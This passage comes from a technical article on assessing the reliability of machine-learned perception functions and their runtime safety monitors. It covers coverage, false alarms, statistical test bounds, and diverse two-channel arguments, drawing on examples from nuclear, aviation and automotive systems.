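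For each combination of input and wrong output, a deterministic checker either raises an alarm or does not. Coverage is the proportion of combinations that raise an alarm, weighted by how often each combination occurs. The weights depend on the program's faults and on the operational profile, so a change in either can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini concede that the extremes are unlikely, but they object that people who apply a coverage figure to a new setting rarely offer any argument about how large the error might be.

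Averaging over conditions can also give the wrong result when nothing has changed. Take the detector that misses 30 percent of signs in low sun and 1 percent otherwise, at an airport where a fifth of the images have low sun. Suppose a monitor catches half of the misses in low sun and 95 percent of the others. Weighted by how common the conditions are, its coverage is 86 percent, which would give a residual hazard rate of 0.95 percent. The actual coverage is 55 percent and the actual rate is 3.0 percent, because most of the misses occur in low sun. If the monitor were strong in low sun and weak elsewhere, the same calculation would overstate the hazard rate. Popov and Strigini express the discrepancy as a covariance between how often the program fails on an input and how well the checker covers that input. Nobody knows the sign of this covariance in advance, so multiplying the program's average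 failure rate by the checker's does not even give a bound on the hazard rate. The coverage average should instead weight each condition by its share of the failures, which requires knowing where this particular function fails.

### When multiplication is justified

Separate measurements of f and c can be combined if the failures used to measure coverage are a fair sample of those that will occur in service. Popov and Strigini give the example of cosmic rays corrupting a computer's memory, which happens too rarely to wait for enough events. Engineers can instead expose the computer to more intense radiation of the same kind, with the same spatial distribution, and count how many of the resulting errors its checks catch. The coverage figure carries over because the extra intensity makes faults more frequent without changing their mix. The faults must still be far enough apart that the computer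 finishes handling one before the next strikes, which engineers can check.

There is no comparable argument for using faults that researchers plant in software, because the planted faults may be nothing like the real ones. The same doubt applies to learned functions when researchers add noise or fog to images to obtain more failures. Coverage measured on those failures holds in service only if the function fails there for similar reasons.

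Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give a different justification in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. It was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

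Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
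3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether the next demand is one that defeats A. The two events are therefore independent, given their probabilities, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The third step would not work if it used B's failure rate instead of its probability of imperfection. Some demands are harder than others, so B is more likely than average to fail on a demand on which A fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which is usually positive and hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to estimate the covariance by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

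Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about the two may be linked, for instance if the same people misunderstood the requirements of both channels. A longer technical report of the same title by Littlewood and Rushby (2009) puts such shared causes in a separate term C, the probability that a common fault makes the whole system certain to fail. With C at 1 in 100,000 and both other probabilities at 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 1.1 in 100,000. Shared causes account for ten elevenths of the bound, so improving either channel would hardly lower it. This value of C is realistic because British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

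The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a continuously operating function. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of undetected failures by the function's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for mechanisms that the two share. The shared term matters because of incidents like one in 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was issuing correct commands that never reached the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. The rule for ignoring the warnings and the choice of the active fuel computer relied on the same flawed idea of when a fuel computer was healthy.

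### Whether a learned monitor can qualify

Once a monitor misses a dangerous failure in testing, it can no longer be claimed perfect, so p_B equals 1 and the bound rises to the function's own failure rate, as if there were no monitor. Learned monitors miss failures in almost every experiment. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) judge in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that possible perfection is unattainable for neural networks in real applications because their failures are too easy to find.

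A weaker condition exists. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny number ε. This suits the evidence better, since no run of successful tests can distinguish a perfect channel from one that almost never fails. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

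P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

For a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 percent chance that the channel never fails. But the first term does not contain p_A, because A might also fail on all of the few demands on which B fails. The bound can therefore never fall much below ε, however good A is. A learned monitor would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all demands to reach that level. The three runway monitors of Dario and colleagues together missed failures on more than 1 image in 10.

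Simple rules, such as a check that the aircraft is within its permitted approach cone, are better candidates. Engineers can prove that a short program implements such a rule correctly, but this does not prove that violations of the rule coincide with failures of the function. Littlewood and Rushby stress that a monitor can be perfect with respect to the property it checks, while the match between that property and the dangerous event varies from case to case and has to be measured as a reliability. For a learned function, this match is the monitor's coverage. A flawless check of image brightness catches only the network errors that occur in unusually bright or dark images, and retraining can change what share of the errors those are.

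The best solution is a monitor that does part of the function's job using a different method. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a car's learned perception network with a conventional algorithm that finds obstacles in data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Under stated conditions, geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects every obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so retraining the network cannot weaken it. The guarantee also sets a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time.

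The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is or where it will move, and low obstacles fall below the line. To calculate coverage over all dangerous failures, engineers still need to know what share of them involve obstacles above the line, which depends on the network. The monitor may also come to depend directly on learned components. Bansal and colleagues want it to use the output of a learned lane detector, which safety standards normally forbid, and they derive conditions for doing so without losing the guarantee. Their analysis traces how faults pass from one component to the next, and treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. This independence is only in the design, so a dirty camera that serves two learned components can still cause errors in both at once.

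### The false-alarm budget

A target for coverage needs a matching limit on false alarms. Suppose the function fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the monitor detects 99 percent of failures and wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct outputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, the function fails on 100, and the monitor detects 99 of those failures. It also rejects 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are real.

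With a for the false-alarm rate and d for detection capability, the share of alarms that are real is

f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a).

Improving the function lowers the share of alarms that are real. If the function failed on 1 input in 10,000 and the monitor stayed equally good, only 1 percent of alarms would be real. A pilot or driver who has seen 99 false alarms for every real one may well ignore the next, and then detection no longer prevents harm. For half of the alarms to be real at the original failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

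The number of decisions often sets a stricter limit. A monitor that judges ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 360 wrong rejections an hour. If the operator will accept one wrong rejection in ten hours, the rate per image can be at most 1 in 360,000. Wrong rejections tend to come in runs, so people would notice fewer separate alarms than this calculation gives. Even so, a rate of 1 percent, which looks good in a test report, can be too high for the monitor to be useful in a vehicle.

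False alarms can also cause harm. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had rejected the measured roll rate, more than 40 degrees per second, as physically implausible, concluded that a data connection had failed and triggered a reset. The roll rate was real. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, and they include both kinds of failure in one sum, each multiplied by its cost. In the notation used here, the expected harm per input is

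(cost of a missed failure) × f × (1 − c) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − f) × a.

With the numbers from the start of this example, and assuming every detection prevents the harm, the monitor reduces expected harm only if a missed failure is more than about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. When a car overlooks a pedestrian, the ratio is probably far higher if a false alarm only slows the car. This is less clear if a false alarm triggers full braking in dense traffic.

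Designers can therefore also meet the budget by making the reaction gentler. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, when a planned manoeuvre violates the monitor's safety constraints, the monitor first requests another from the learned planner that satisfies them. The car takes the monitor's own safe action, such as a full stop, only if the new plan fails the same check.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

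Machine-learning researchers study the same trade-off in classifiers that may abstain. They use "coverage" to mean the share of inputs that the classifier answers, not the share of failures caught. A classifier that answers every input has 100 percent coverage in their sense but catches none of its own errors.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for when a classifier should abstain. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of t, the classifier should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − t of being right. If the loss from an error is 100 times the loss from a rejection, this threshold is 99 percent. The rule rejects the inputs most likely to be wrong first, so each further rejection removes fewer errors and more correct answers. It is optimal only if the probabilities are right, because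 a network that assigns high probabilities to wrong answers will answer when it should abstain.

*On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the curve that relates the share of inputs a classifier answers to the error rate among those answers. It shows that a classifier can reach zero error by answering only when every model that fits the training data would give the same answer, though in unfavourable cases it would answer nothing. This result requires that one of the candidate models is exactly right and that the labels contain no errors, and neither is safe to assume for camera images. Nobody can check every neural network that would fit a training set, either.

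The curve is still useful for judging a monitor. If φ is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts and r is the error rate among them, the residual hazard rate is φ × r. In the runway experiment, the monitors accepted 592 of 1,000 images, and the network was wrong on 105 of those, so r is 17.7 percent, compared with 20.2 percent without monitors. The monitors caught 48 percent of the failures, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 percent. Most of the apparent reduction in hazard, from 202 failures to 105, therefore came from discarding many images rather than from picking out the bad ones, which readers cannot tell from the 48 percent figure alone.

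### A guarantee for the accepted outputs

Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee for the network and its monitor together. Their monitor, like one of the runway monitors, uses boxes that enclose values recorded inside the network. A box is good or bad depending on whether its values led to right or wrong answers. In service, the monitor accepts an output if the network's values fall inside a good box and rejects it if they fall inside a bad one.

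The guarantee has two levels. The first uses the known inputs in each box to establish, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error rate in that box is at most ε. The second bounds how often future inputs will fall outside the boxes, where the monitor has no basis for a confident judgement. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work.

If the monitor rejects everything outside the good boxes and the error rate in each good box is at most ε, the residual hazard rate is also at most ε. If the bound for each of n boxes holds with confidence 1 − δ, they all hold together with confidence at least 1 − nδ. For 1,000 boxes and an overall confidence of 99.9 percent, δ must be 1 in a million. To show an error rate below 1 percent at that confidence, each box needs about 1,400 independent inputs without a single error, or 1.4 million altogether. These must be new inputs, because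 those used to determine where a box lies would give biased evidence of its error rate. For a target error rate of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 140 million.

The guarantee takes a lot of work, but it avoids the main mistake in this subject. It applies to the outputs that the system actually uses, so nobody has to assume that a coverage figure from an earlier network still holds. Retraining changes the network's internal values, however, and the developers must then draw and test the boxes again.

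### Adding scope and label errors to the sum

The residual hazard formula leaves out use of the system outside its ODD and wrong labels in the test data, both of which every safety argument must cover. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes both in one calculation. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The illustrative requirement is that the component overlook a sign without giving a warning in at most 2 in 1,000 cases, with 99.99 percent confidence in the statistical estimates.

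Let p be an upper bound on the failure rate within the intended scope, s the share of uses outside it, d a lower bound on the share of in-scope failures that a monitor detects, and g the share of out-of-scope uses that the system detects. The probability of an unsafe output is then at most

p × (1 − s) × (1 − d) + s × (1 − g).

The first term is the residual hazard formula restricted to the intended scope. The second assumes that the component always fails outside the scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything else. (Kläs and colleagues write 1 − s − d in place of the product (1 − s) × (1 − d), which changes the result by less than one in a million here.)

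They then add the pieces of evidence one at a time. From fleet data and expert judgement, they estimate the rate of out-of-scope use at 5 in 10,000. Such use occurs, for instance, when a car crosses into France or the design of the signs changes. In a test, a monitor detects 85 of about 200 failures, or 42 percent, but with so few failures they can claim only 30 percent at the required confidence. Satellite positioning detects 99 percent of the cases in which the car has left Germany, and these cases make up half of all out-of-scope use. Finally, 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, and they assume that every wrong label hides a real failure. The table shows the highest failure rate that the test may then support.

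| Evidence included | Limit on p if labels are perfect | Limit if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus detection of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus detection of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

These limits apply to the upper confidence bound, so the observed rate must be lower. With testing only and perfect labels, the component must overlook fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images, and fewer than 64 with the label errors.

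Label errors raise the lowest failure rate that testing can support by more than the monitor reduces it. Under the worst-case assumption, no test can support a failure rate below the rate of wrong labels, so a target of 1 in 10,000 would require a label error rate at least ten times lower than the present one. Use outside the scope also limits how low the failure rate can be. At a rate of 5 in 10,000, it would exceed the target by itself, however good the network, unless the system detected at least four fifths of it.

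Kläs and colleagues restrict which monitors may enter the calculation. They accept satellite positioning because developers can estimate how well it works. They recommend learned out-of-distribution detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to quantify their detection capability, since developers have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs to measure it on. Developers can measure only the false-alarm rate, or compare such detectors with each other on chosen datasets.

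The last two rows are based on a more generous assumption, that the monitor also catches 30 percent of the failures hidden by wrong labels. The developers measured that figure on failures they could see, and the hidden ones may differ because, as Kläs and colleagues themselves note, images that are hard to label are often also hard for the network. Without this assumption, the final limit would be about 0.0011 instead of 0.0015.

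## Tests on labelled data: failure rates, confidence and differences between conditions

The formula for the residual hazard rate uses the failure rate and the coverage. The most direct way to measure them is to run the function and its monitor on inputs that people have labelled with the correct answers, and count the errors. It is harder to estimate how far the error rates in one test may differ from those in service.

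### From a count to a bound

Suppose a function fails on each input independently with the same probability p. The probability that it has no failures on n test inputs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, a test of 299 inputs would produce no failures slightly less than 5 percent of the time. A developer who sees this result can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the function fails on at most 1 percent of inputs. For small p, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 inputs without a failure give a bound of 1 in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the sign detector, would give a weaker bound of about 1 in 45 from the same 3,000 inputs.

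Each failure raises the bound, which is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. If a function fails once in 3,000 inputs, its measured failure rate is 1 in 3,000, but the test supports only the claim that the true rate is below about 1 in 630.

At a 95 percent confidence level, the procedure gives a bound that is too low in at most one test in twenty. A developer who tests twenty versions of a function, all slightly too unreliable, should therefore expect about one of them to pass.

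The Bayesian approach treats the failure probability itself as uncertain. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believes before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after r successes and s failures the probability of success x follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

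xʳ · (1 − x)ˢ.

With a uniform prior, the posterior distribution of the failure rate after r failures and s successes has mean (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), as if the test had included one extra success and one extra failure. After a test with no failures, its 95 percent limit is almost the same as the confidence bound. The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because before any test it gives a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 a probability of only 1 in 1,000.

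### A recall of 98 percent, discounted twice

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) applied the Beta distribution to a network that classifies German traffic signs. In their example, a motorway autopilot must hand control back to the driver at construction sites, so missing a construction sign is dangerous. The test set had 12,629 images, of which 480 showed construction signs. The network recognised 470 of those and missed 10, a recall of 98 percent.

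They express this result in subjective logic. An "opinion" in this calculus divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

For the construction signs, belief, disbelief and uncertainty are 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. Every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, so up to this point subjective logic is only another way of writing the count. Herd and Burton give an interval of 0.956 to 0.991 and suggest assuming a recall of 95.6 percent. They call it a 95 percent interval, but it matches a 99 percent interval of the distribution, whose 95 percent interval is about 0.962 to 0.989.

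Herd and Burton next discount the opinion according to the network's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match the outcomes. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability the network gave and the true outcome (1 or 0). The score for construction signs was 0.004, which is good, and they take this as a reason to trust the recall figure at a level of t ≈ 0.995. They multiply belief and disbelief by t and add the amount removed to uncertainty, which rises to about 0.01. The interval widens to between 0.94 and 0.994, and they lower their conservative estimate to 94 percent.

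They then reduce the lower limit again to account for combinations of conditions missing from the dataset, such as rain at night on a wet road. They did not measure the share of combinations the dataset contains, but tried several values. The lower limit falls to 0.91 if the dataset contains 99 percent of the combinations, and to 0.70 if it contains 90 percent.

The first reduction, from 98 to 95.6 percent, follows from the sample size, while the later ones depend on the choice of operator. Recall counts right answers, so it doesn't depend on how well the network's probabilities are calibrated. Discounting for calibration still widens the interval about as much as discarding half of the 480 images would, and discounting for a coverage of 90 percent is equivalent to keeping fewer than 20. The data don't show that these amounts are right. The true recall could be well below 0.70 if the network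 fails completely in a condition missing from the test data, but the extra width is unnecessary if it performs as well there as elsewhere. Herd and Burton acknowledge that only empirical work can show how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

### The monitor's sample is the function's failures

The same statistics apply to a monitor, but only inputs on which the function fails count towards the monitor's detection capability. To show 99 percent detection with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs 299 failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the function fails on 1 input in 10,000, finding that many failures takes about 3 million labelled inputs.

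| Detection capability to show | Failures needed if the monitor catches all | Failures needed if it misses one | Labelled inputs at 1 failure in 10,000, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 290,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 590,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 30 million |

Improving the function makes its monitor's detection rate harder to measure, because that rate is estimated from the function's failures, which become rarer. If the function fails on 1 input in 100, collecting 299 failures takes about 30,000 inputs. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because it is measured on correct outputs, which are plentiful.

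Splitting the safety target between function and monitor does not by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detection capability of 99 percent give a residual hazard rate of 1 in a million. Demonstrating that rate directly, by running the function and monitor together, would also take 3 million inputs without a missed failure. Measuring the failure rate and detection capability separately saves effort only if the developer can obtain failures more easily than by waiting for them to occur.

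The failures also have to be independent, like the images in Pai's test. The runway experiment described earlier produced about 450 failures, and the monitors' measured detection capability was 48 percent. If each failure were independent, the interval around that estimate would be 43 to 53 percent. But the images showed only 79 runways, so the real interval is probably wider.

Developers can save labelling work by using sampling methods that pick inputs on which a misclassification is likely and then correct for the uneven selection, so that the estimated failure rate stays unbiased. This works much less well for the monitor than for the function, because the sample rarely includes the failures that the monitor misses, which the developer most needs to count. Suppose a million inputs contain 100 failures, and a low confidence score flags 10,000 inputs that include 50 of them. The developer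 labels all the flagged inputs and a random 1 percent of the rest. On average, the random sample contains half a failure, and each failure found there counts as 100. The estimated total is therefore 50 if the sample contains no failure and 150 if it contains one. If the monitor relies on the same confidence score, its true detection capability is 50 percent, but the estimate is 100 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second.

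### Whether induced failures can stand in for natural ones

Developers can induce failures quickly by adding noise, blur or fog to images, or by searching for small changes that cause the network to make errors. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures occur in use. Induced failures belong to debug testing. They show that a weakness exists, but not how much it contributes to the failure rate in use.

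Induced failures are also a problem for measuring a monitor, because the monitor may react to the method used to induce them. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor rejected about 95 percent of the images with the heaviest artificial fog, while the network was wrong on 29 percent. Even if the network was wrong on every image the monitor accepted, the monitor caught more than 80 percent of the failures in that fog. On the original images, all three monitors together caught 48 percent of the failures. The OOD monitor's high detection rate in fog mostly reflects its ability to detect fog.

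Induced failures are more useful if developers separate them by cause. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of the failures in fog and 40 percent of all others, and fog accounts for a fifth of the failures in use. Its detection capability is then 51 percent. The developer can measure the detection rate for fog with artificial fog, provided it resembles real fog. But fog's share of failures has to be measured from natural failures, and so does the detection rate for the other failures if nobody knows what causes them.

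Even a small set of natural failures is a valuable check on a detection figure obtained from induced failures. If the monitor catches all of thirty natural failures, that supports a detection capability of only 90 percent, but three misses would be enough to reject a figure of 99 percent. Missing an induced failure that could plausibly occur in service reveals a real gap in the monitor, whereas catching thousands of induced failures may be weak evidence that it will catch natural ones.

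### One average over many conditions

A pooled failure rate can hide conditions in which the function performs badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating performance separately for each condition. They divide the ODD into situations, which are combinations of properties such as weather and time of day. For each situation, they use an opinion in subjective logic to represent how often the function succeeds. They use a separate set of opinions to represent how often each situation occurs.

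The object detector YOLOv12-Large was trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and tested on the collection's 10,000 validation images. Each person visible in an image counted as one trial, and the detector passed if it found the person.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
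| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not show how low recall is in fog. The fog figure is based on 22 people, and the corresponding Beta distribution gives a 95 percent probability that recall is between 0.10 and 0.44. Several of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, which would make the true interval wider. The data are still enough to conclude that the detector does worse in fog at dawn or dusk than on clear days. Herd and colleagues would restrict the detector's use in such conditions or first collect more data there.

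None of these values is a rate of dangerous failures. A distant, half-hidden person counts the same as one standing in front of the car, which Herd and colleagues name as a weakness.

#### How the estimates are updated

When the situation is known, each new success or failure adds 1 to that situation's count. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the observation by probability. If situation A has a probability of 80 percent and situation B 20 percent, a failure adds 0.8 to A's failures and 0.2 to B's. Herd and colleagues intend this method for functions that run in "shadow mode", where the outputs are recorded but do not control the vehicle.

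To get one overall figure, Herd and colleagues weight the situations by how often they occur. This gives the same recall as pooling, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty. Expressed as intervals, the margin is about ±0.6 percentage points for the pooled recall and ±2.8 for the weighted recall. They consider the pooled interval too narrow because pooling hides how little evidence there is for rare situations.

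That criticism does not apply if the test images are a random sample of what the car will meet. The pooled interval is then correct, even though recall differs between situations, because the sample contains each situation in the right proportion. The pooled figure is misleading when the car is used somewhere with a different mix of situations, or when the figure is used to judge one particular situation. Those are good reasons to estimate recall separately for each situation, regardless of the factor of 21.

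#### Sensitivity and limits

Herd and colleagues simulated eight situations with failure rates they had set. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. When they changed the prior expectation of success from 0.1 to 0.9 on the real images, the estimate for clear days barely changed, but the estimate for fog rose from 0.217 to 0.283.

Their most extreme case, a truck on a foggy night, occurred only once, and the detector missed it. They estimate a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, and contrast this with a "traditional" recall of exactly zero. The comparison is unfair, because traditional statistics can also provide a 95 percent confidence bound, which for this single miss allows a recall of up to 0.95.

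Errors in identifying the situation are more serious. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations, as a faulty weather classifier might. They conclude that this mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false precision, but their formulas suggest otherwise for rare situations. Moving 1 percent of the clear-day evidence into fog adds about 28 detections and 15 misses to the 22 fog observations. The estimated recall doubles from 0.25 to 0.51 and its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate becomes less accurate but appears more certain. Splitting each observation between situations by probability can have the same effect without any misclassification, if the system gives fog a 1 percent chance on every clear day.

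The number of situations is another obstacle. Twelve properties with three possible values each produce 531,441 combinations, most of which would have no data. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging situations in a hierarchy but leave this to future work. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation is constant, gives old observations the same weight as new ones, and cannot account for conditions that nobody thought to list.

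### Weighting by use

Once each condition has its own failure rate, developers can calculate the rate for any operational profile. Dong and colleagues write the overall failure probability as

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the failure probability in part i of the input space and Opᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall there. For a recall figure, the weights are the shares of people encountered in each situation.

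If a car meets 70 percent of pedestrians on clear days, 25 percent on rainy nights and 5 percent in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector's overall recall, based on the table above, is 0.61. With shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent, it is 0.54. In the second case, fog accounts for only a fifth of the encounters but contributes most of the uncertainty, because there are only 22 observations in fog. Labelling another hundred people in fog would improve the estimate far more than labelling another thousand on clear days.

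Dong and colleagues apply the formula after dividing the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. They estimate from the collected data how often inputs fall in each cell. They then generate random inputs within each cell, count how many the network misclassifies, and add up the results, weighting each cell by its estimated frequency.

In their main example, Dong and colleagues divide a square of input points into 62,500 cells. The network misclassified 1.8 percent of the test points, but the method gave a failure probability of only 0.49 percent. They attribute the gap to the network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change its answer. A less reassuring explanation is that many cells contain no data. Nobody knows the right answer in those cells, so the method adopts the network's own majority answer, and a network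 that is consistently wrong throughout such a cell counts as right. The upper bound they report, also 0.49 percent, is doubtful too, because it follows from their formula only if the column they label as variance contains standard deviations. Otherwise it should be about 0.88 percent.

For images, there are far too many cells to handle individually, so the method compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimates the profile from those, and tests a random selection of cells. The results can conflict with ordinary testing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training the network to resist deliberate disturbances raised its test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent but lowered the failure probability the method calculated. Which network is more reliable depends on whether inputs in service resemble the clean test images or the disturbed ones.

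#### Unrepresentative data

All these calculations depend on how the test data relate to real use. Dong and colleagues assume in their basic method that the data follow the operational profile, but warn that this assumption often fails because developers balance their training data so that a network learns every category. The hypothetical sign detector from the earlier sections would miss 15.5 percent of signs in a balanced test with half the images in low sun, compared with 1.6 percent at the airport, where low sun is rare. A test set collected around noon would give a miss rate of 1 percent, which is too optimistic.

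Weighting corrects such an imbalance if the data include every relevant condition and label it correctly. It cannot correct for a missing condition, and it makes little difference if the failures depend on something nobody recorded. For example, pedestrians in dark clothing at night may be much harder to detect than others, but the BDD100K categories of weather and time of day would not distinguish them from other pedestrians at night.

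#### Wrong labels

Wrong labels limit how low a failure rate a test can support, as the previous section showed, and they distort the measured detection capability even more. In the test with 3 million inputs, a function that fails on 1 in 10,000 produces 300 failures. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, about 3,000 images that the function handled correctly are also counted as failures, and a good monitor raises no alarm on nearly all of them. A monitor that detects 99 percent of real failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would then appear to detect only about 10 percent.

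Developers can correct this error by checking the 3,300 disagreements between function and label by hand. They cannot find the opposite error this way, because if the labeller overlooks the same hard-to-see pedestrian as the network, function and label agree and the failure is not counted. If the monitor catches 297 of 300 counted failures but misses another 30 that were not counted, the developer reports a detection rate of 99 percent when the true rate is 90 percent. To find the uncounted failures, someone has to relabel a sample of the inputs on which function and label agree, preferably using better information than the original image, such as a lidar scan.

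### Where testing alone stops

Tests to measure very low failure rates would take impossibly long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have a failure probability of no more than 1 in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. A single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

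Running tests faster than real time helps only in special cases. A flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second, so its probability of failing on each input must be no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that needs only one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Cameras, by contrast, produce inputs frequently. Developers can replay stored images on many computers at once, but they still need the correct answer for each one.

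Finding and fixing errors does not remove the need for long testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Errors that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and those that remain cause failures rarely, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so confidence in the fix requires another long period without failures. This applies even more to a learned function, since retraining can change its response to any input.

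Littlewood and Strigini do not regard the targets as absurd. Even at a rate of 1 failure in a billion hours, a critical system has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They conclude that combining test results with other evidence could raise the reliability one can demonstrate, but not enough for such targets.

Herd and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock's study of road vehicles, *Driving to Safety* (2016), for the conclusion that mileage alone is an impractical way to show that catastrophic events are rare enough. By the rule of three, if the limit were one death per 100 million miles, the developer would need 300 million miles without a death, all with the same version of the software.

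This does not rule out testing for more modest targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in all cases. The 15,000 encounters needed for Pai's sign detector are expensive but feasible.

### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing needed by using evidence that assessors already have, for example from the development process or similar systems. However, assessors may choose a prior because it is convenient. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below this target", and the method uses, of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

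Such caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a program must handle before an assessor can be 99 percent sure that it will also handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates needs between 39,000 and 47,000. One failure raises the total to 9,229 with the uniform prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 for the more cautious assessor. They also cite an earlier result that restarting the count from zero after fixing an error is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing.

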